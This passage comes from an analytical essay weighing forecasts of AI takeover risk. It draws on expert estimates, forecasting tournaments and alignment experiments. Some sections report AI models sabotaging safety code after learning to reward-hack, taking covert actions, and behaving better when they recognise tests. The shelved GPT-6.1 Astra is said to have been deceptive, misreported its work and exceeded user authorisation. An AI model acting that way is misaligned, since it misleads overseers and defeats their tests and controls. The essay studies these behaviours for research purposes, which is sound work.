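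The concerned participants mostly expected very capable AI this century, so in their view much depends on whether it has the right aims. The sceptics also doubted several other steps in the takeover model, and they distrust theoretical arguments such as a solution "in principle". A panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether such a solution existed, so the fall to 2% partly reflects that group's trust in its own experts.

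Both groups gave the solution only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. If the concerned group's median answers came from one person, learning whether the solution had arrived by then would change her estimate of the risk by about two percentage points on average. Learning whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had said by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved would change hers by about eight points on average. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 6% if it happened and about 32% if it didn't.

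A more modest question was whether there would be a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and was still good at a wide range of other tasks. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance by 2030, and if it happened, their median would fall to 8%. Refusing to describe violence has little to do with stopping a takeover, but such a model would show that developers could guarantee something about how a model behaves. Usually they can say only that it behaves well most of the time.

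### What the five researchers say now

None of the five seems to have said that their estimate has halved. Paul Christiano, who has the clearest record, appears to have become more worried. He leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. In his 2023 post *My views on doom*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

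In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His statement at the time cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason for fearing a loss of control very soon (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said, speaking for himself and not for the board, that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

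If his estimate had halved since 2023, it would now be 11%. A 10% risk in the next year would then leave one percentage point for all later years, which is hard to believe of someone who expects AI to keep improving. The comparison is rough, because "more like 10% than 1%" is a loose phrase and a takeover isn't the same event as an existential catastrophe. It still clearly suggests that he has become more worried.

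The reasons an OpenAI board member gave for his estimate of AI takeover risk are less clear evidence about alignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are evidence that AI is improving quickly, which could make a researcher more worried even if she thinks alignment is exactly as hard as she did in 2023, because she expects to have less time to solve it.

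Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has given two estimates of AI risk that could be mistaken for a change of view. In August 2025, Зеркало.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%* relayed his estimate to The Times that the chance of human extinction was at least 95% if the world stayed on its course. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, he said it looked more than 50% likely "that we don't have a decade". The earlier figure had no deadline and assumed that nobody changed course, while the later one covers ten years and makes no such assumption. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the lower figure doesn't show that his estimate nearly halved.

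Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was one of the insiders Palisade interviewed in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Without an earlier figure for the same event, we can't tell whether his estimate has risen or fallen.

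Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, published an article on alignment with his colleague Anca Dragan in September but didn't give a probability. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times, they saw a worrying decline in how much of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning people could follow, but thought companies could continue building more capable models if they designed them to keep their reasoning readable. Richard Ngo doesn't seem to have published a new figure.

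The 2023 forecasts imply that this silence should itself worry the concerned group a little. Suppose one of them now thinks there is only a 5% chance, instead of 20%, that three of the five will report a halving by 2030. On the group's median answers, her estimate should rise from about 27% to 31%:

0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 32.4% = 31%

### What experiments have found

One surprising result of 2025 was that a small amount of bad training in one area can make a model misbehave in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to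 these questions.

The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests saying the user needed it for a computer security class. This model didn't become hostile, so the cause seems to be what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions rather than the code itself.

That experiment used deliberately bad training data. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic conditions (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated ways. When they asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

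Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Both studies give reasons for optimism. Traits seem to be linked, so training a model to be honest in some situations might make it honest in others, and the Anthropic team found a simple remedy for much of the damage. But nobody had predicted the original effect from theory, which is worrying. The remedy also worked on a kind of cheating that the researchers knew about, whereas a developer may not know which of its training tasks reward cheating.

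A third study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), tested deliberate deception. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured "covert actions", such as lying to the user, secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

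A thirtyfold improvement would be excellent news if it held outside the tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out that part of it came from models recognising the tests. After training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers made a model more confident that it was being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less confident, it took more.

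Newer models seem to behave the same way. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to match what they infer the evaluator wants.

### Why passing a test can teach so little

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is well aligned and a 50% chance that it behaves well only when someone is watching. A well-aligned model passes her test 99% of the time, failing occasionally by accident. A model that behaves well only when watched usually recognises the test, so it passes 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that a model that passes is well aligned:

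(0.50 × 0.99) ÷ (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 51%

The tester has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of model nearly always pass. Even if the model passed ten tests like this one, her confidence in it would reach only 60%, and that assumes each test gives a watchful model an independent chance to slip up.

Now suppose she builds a test that looks exactly like ordinary work. A well-aligned model still passes 99% of the time, but a model that behaves well only when watched now passes just 20% of the time:

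(0.50 × 0.99) ÷ (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 83%

A second pass on an independent test of this kind would take her to 96%.

| Test | Well-aligned model passes | Model that behaves only when watched passes | Chance it is aligned after a pass | Chance it is aligned after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Disguised as ordinary work | 99% | 20% | 83% | 1% |

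The example also shows why experts can read the same test results and keep disagreeing without being stubborn. After one pass on the recognisable test, an optimist who started at 95% would still be at about 95%, and a pessimist who started at 20% would be at about 21%.

It is hard to build a disguised test for the behaviour that matters most. A developer can hide a chance to cheat among thousands of real programming tasks, but it can't safely give a model a real chance to seize a data centre. If the developer simulates that chance instead, a capable model may detect the simulation.

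Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, which is why Shah and Dragan want companies to keep it readable. But Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Christiano thinks nobody has yet shown that this kind of monitoring works for advanced systems, or that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones.

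### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. The model had failed its tests, which is more informative than a pass would have been. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, didn't say which ones. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse it did.

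Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. This improvement may have caused the failure. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. A missing password and a user's instruction not to touch a file can both keep an agent from finishing a task, but the agent has to treat them very differently.

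GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in alignment tests is evidence against the expectation that alignment improves automatically as models become more capable. The failure is more encouraging about deception, because a model that skilfully behaved well only when watched would probably have passed. GPT-6.1 Astra seems either to have been poor at hiding its faults or not to have been trying. OpenAI gave up a major product launch because of the results, which suggests that alignment tests can influence a company's decisions even under strong competition.

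Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the deception, keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and use training that rewards the right behaviour. Nicholas Decker's comparison with aviation safety will look stronger if the repaired model stays honest in tests it can't recognise, and much weaker if it only gets better at telling testers what they want to hear. In an earlier report on misalignment, OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer.

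### How researchers read the evidence

Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over its contract with the American military, is among the more hopeful experts. He says in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that technical work on alignment is going better than expected, but he still puts the chance of doom at 25%. These views are compatible because people could use well-aligned systems to do terrible things, and Turner had told McLean that he thought an AI takeover was possible only if a person ordered it. Overall risk estimates can therefore be a misleading measure of progress on alignment.

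Christiano thinks the main problem is what training rewards. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that present methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that is the usual outcome, falling rates of detected cheating could be a bad sign. The Anthropic study suggests that cleverer cheating isn't inevitable, because its remedy worked without penalising cheating.

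Christiano expects better scoring and fewer opportunities to cheat to help with the next few generations of models. But Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Three independent methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³), but the current approaches probably aren't independent, since a system that can fool one kind of monitor may be able to fool another. Developers would also need to know which method had worked before relying on it. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving, which requires people to trust the research of systems they can't yet align.

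Soares raises a more basic objection in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He told Mounk that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line and correct it, whereas AI developers adjust trillions of numbers without knowing what each one does. Nobody can repair a model that way, but the experiments of 2025 show that researchers can sometimes find which training caused a fault and remove much of it without understanding the numbers, much as doctors used effective drugs long before knowing how the drugs worked. Whether that is good enough depends on how many failures the world can withstand while developers learn.

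### What would show that either side is wrong

These findings would count strongly against the takeover model or against the optimistic model, in which ordinary training and repair are enough:

| Finding | Counts against | Could researchers have it by 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers remove a kind of deception, and it stays away in several generations of more capable models, even in tests the models can't recognise | Takeover model | Yes |
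| Auditors reliably find harmful aims that another team has secretly trained into models, then find none in the leading models | Takeover model | Probably for planted aims, less surely for aims that arise by themselves |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution that should work | Takeover model | Unlikely; both groups said 5% in 2023 |
| Systems that surpass people have real opportunities to take power and leave them alone | Takeover model | Only if such systems exist by then |
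| The same deception keeps returning in new forms after repairs | Optimistic model | Yes, perhaps within two years |
| Leading models at several companies do worse on the same alignment tests as they become more capable | Optimistic model | Yes, if companies publish comparable results |
| An agent tries to gain lasting control over people when nobody has staged the situation | Optimistic model | Yes, if such an agent exists and someone catches it |

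GPT-6.1 Astra is a single example of a more capable model doing worse, on tests that nobody outside the company has seen, and it would take several more to make a pattern. The last finding in the table would be the most serious. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, but he says the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. If agents in a later incident showed both that view of people and that ambition, it would be very hard to argue that ordinary training was giving them the right aims.

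By 2030, optimists could be proved wrong more easily than supporters of the takeover model, because today's systems could produce any of the findings against optimism, while the best evidence against the takeover model requires systems that don't exist yet. Until then, a supporter of that model can answer every success by saying that the system was too weak to gain anything by pretending. That is reasonable for now, but she should say in advance how capable a system would have to be for her to stop giving that answer. One possible threshold is the superintelligence in Christiano's own forecast. He told Patel that, unless the industry slows down, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If systems that outperform people at almost everything had worked for several years with real access to money and computers, and independent investigators had found no attempt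 to gain control, it would no longer be believable that the systems were too weak to try.

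## Whether progress is fast and society keeps up

Christiano thinks AI could far surpass people within a year. The sceptics of 2023 also expected powerful AI, but their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues counted humans as displaced only if AI had at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023.

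Disagreement about when developers will build highly capable systems can't explain most of this 405-year gap, because the median sceptic thought such systems would very probably exist by 2100. If one person held both views, she would expect about 350 years between the arrival of such systems and the point where they mattered more than people did. She would have to think something slows capable systems in gaining power, such as physical limits, human caution or the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Evidence that AI is improving quickly would therefore resolve only part of her doubt.

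### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. All of them failed the hardest problem that year, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several earned full marks in July 2026.

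The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this result and three others:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
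| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But all four depend on the same general improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong about all four. The true combined factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

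The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions that had been resolved. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general habit of underestimating new technology therefore doesn't explain the misses on AI.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither worried experts nor calm superforecasters can use their short-range records as proof that they are right about extinction. But most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so accuracy on AI in particular could still be linked to estimates of AI risk.

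Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Expert estimates of AI risk may also change slowly, so a forecast of LEAP's 2030 results should assume no change unless there is a specific reason to expect it.

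### Whether forecasters have caught up

Some forecasters learn from their mistakes faster than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

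Other forecasting records show no bias toward expecting too little progress. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of AI questions from Metaculus tournaments that found the results fell about equally often in every part of the range forecasters had predicted. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the dates AI researchers gave in 2016 for specific milestones were about right. The bias may therefore be limited to particular groups and years.

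*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded the forecasts of 421 survey participants, who were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. The survey was designed to follow something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wrote the analysis with two other groups, including the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
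|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

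The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time people were answering. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI estimates that people would still have forecast only about $19 billion if they had been given a current one.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as the others, so the good forecasts of test scores don't show that their early dates are right. They don't show that *AI 2027* is right either, since its main claim is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed with *AI 2027* that AI might soon outscore experts on most existing tests, so high scores wouldn't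 show which side is right.

LEAP's panel, which is much less worried, has also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast was still off by four years, but the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest.

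LEAP's forecasts of task length have held up no better. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by 8 May 2026, METR had measured a task length of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability, already close to what the median expert (3.4 hours) and the median superforecaster (3.5) expected for the end of the year. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1, and a single new model had just doubled the record, so 2030 looks late unless progress slows sharply.

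Forecasting itself may be another case. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment's business depends on superforecasters, but the objection is fair. LEAP also asked about beating superforecasters, and the July report claims only likely parity.

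Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What those leaders predicted within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he says his own forecasts were also too slow, and his ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI progress matches the tournament results.

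### What rapid progress would do to opinion

The median LEAP expert's 2026 figures for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 (more than 10% of people dying within five years) were 2% after slow progress to 2030 and 10% after rapid progress. The 10% includes a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens by 2030. If progress is rapid and no catastrophe has happened by then, her estimate for the rest of the century should be slightly lower than 10%:

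(10% − 1%) ÷ (100% − 1%) = 9.1%

If experts follow their own forecasts, the median in 2030 should be about 1.9% after slow progress and could reach about 9%, but not much more, after rapid progress. After moderate progress, the scenario that the average expert in 2025 expected to get about half the panel's votes, it would presumably be somewhere in between. A median of 20%, or of 1% after rapid progress, would mean that experts had also changed their minds about how dangerous a given kind of AI is.

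Experts may also disagree about which scenario happened. If half the panel thinks progress was slow and half thinks it was rapid, their risk estimates could move further apart even though everyone has watched the same systems and kept the same theory of the danger.

The scenarios differ in what AI can do in 2030, from assisting people to matching or surpassing the best of them, as well as in how quickly it gets there, so these figures don't show that speed alone makes AI five times as dangerous. People in the rapid scenario would also live alongside such systems for 70 years before 2100.

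Suppose these systems carry a 0.15% risk of catastrophe each year after they arrive, however fast they were developed. The total risk by 2100 is then about 10% if they arrive in 2030 and about 2% if they arrive in 2087. This reproduces both of the experts' figures without assuming that faster development is more dangerous.

The experts, however, seem to consider the early years more dangerous. Their estimate of the risk under rapid progress rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or about 0.2 points a year, and by five over the next 50 years, or about 0.1 points a year. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt.

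Rapid progress and a catastrophe could also share a cause, such as a military race between countries that speeds up AI research and makes war more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasts. A better question for LEAP would describe the same AI systems arriving in either 2030 or 2045, with the same relations between countries, and ask for the risk over the 20 years after they arrive. A higher figure for 2030 would be much clearer evidence that experts think speed itself is dangerous.

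### How governments and developers respond

Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that one happens by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2031. Someone with both views would put the chance by 2031 at about 16%, so before 2030 governments will probably have to decide what to do based on weaker warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

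The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. When the institute published the forecasts, it had recorded no qualifying restriction and was watching GPT-5.6 and related models for one. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't count either, because it was made by the company and not a government.

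LEAP's forecasters drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected governments to restrict a model's release early thought the decision showed that dangerous abilities had arrived, and pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction thought that governments wouldn't need to act if companies restrained themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

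People who think society is coping can cite the restraint of both companies, which each gave up sales from a model they had already built, and the four developers that let METR examine their internal models. They can also cite the fierce public reaction to the July attack, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as support for their view. People who are worried can reply that all the restraint was voluntary, that any of the four developers could have withdrawn from METR's assessment without the public knowing, and that OpenAI took days to notice what its agents had done. The June directive is also weak evidence that the American government would stop a dangerous release, because it was an export control, meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it came after the release.

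The worried side has the stronger argument so far. A company can reverse a voluntary decision when a competitor gets ahead, and it will face the same choice with each new model. An agreement between states would be more reassuring because it could bind rivals at the same time, but only if each country could check the other's laboratories. Such an agreement should change estimates much more than a promise to keep talking.

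It is hard to predict whether a government restriction would raise or lower experts' estimates of AI risk. Blocking a model's release would show that the state can act, which should reassure people who doubted it, but it would also reveal that officials saw a reason to block the model. If an expert who puts the risk at 6% gives even odds of a restriction by 2030 and would drop to 4% if it came, she should rise to 8% if it doesn't. Her colleague may expect the opposite changes because he would treat a restriction mainly as bad news about the model. A survey that asked only whether experts expected a restriction would miss this difference, so LEAP should ask how they would respond to one.

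Governments may act before the experts agree. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. If governments adopted strict controls and nothing terrible happened by 2030, the concerned group could credit the controls, while the sceptics could say the danger had always been small.
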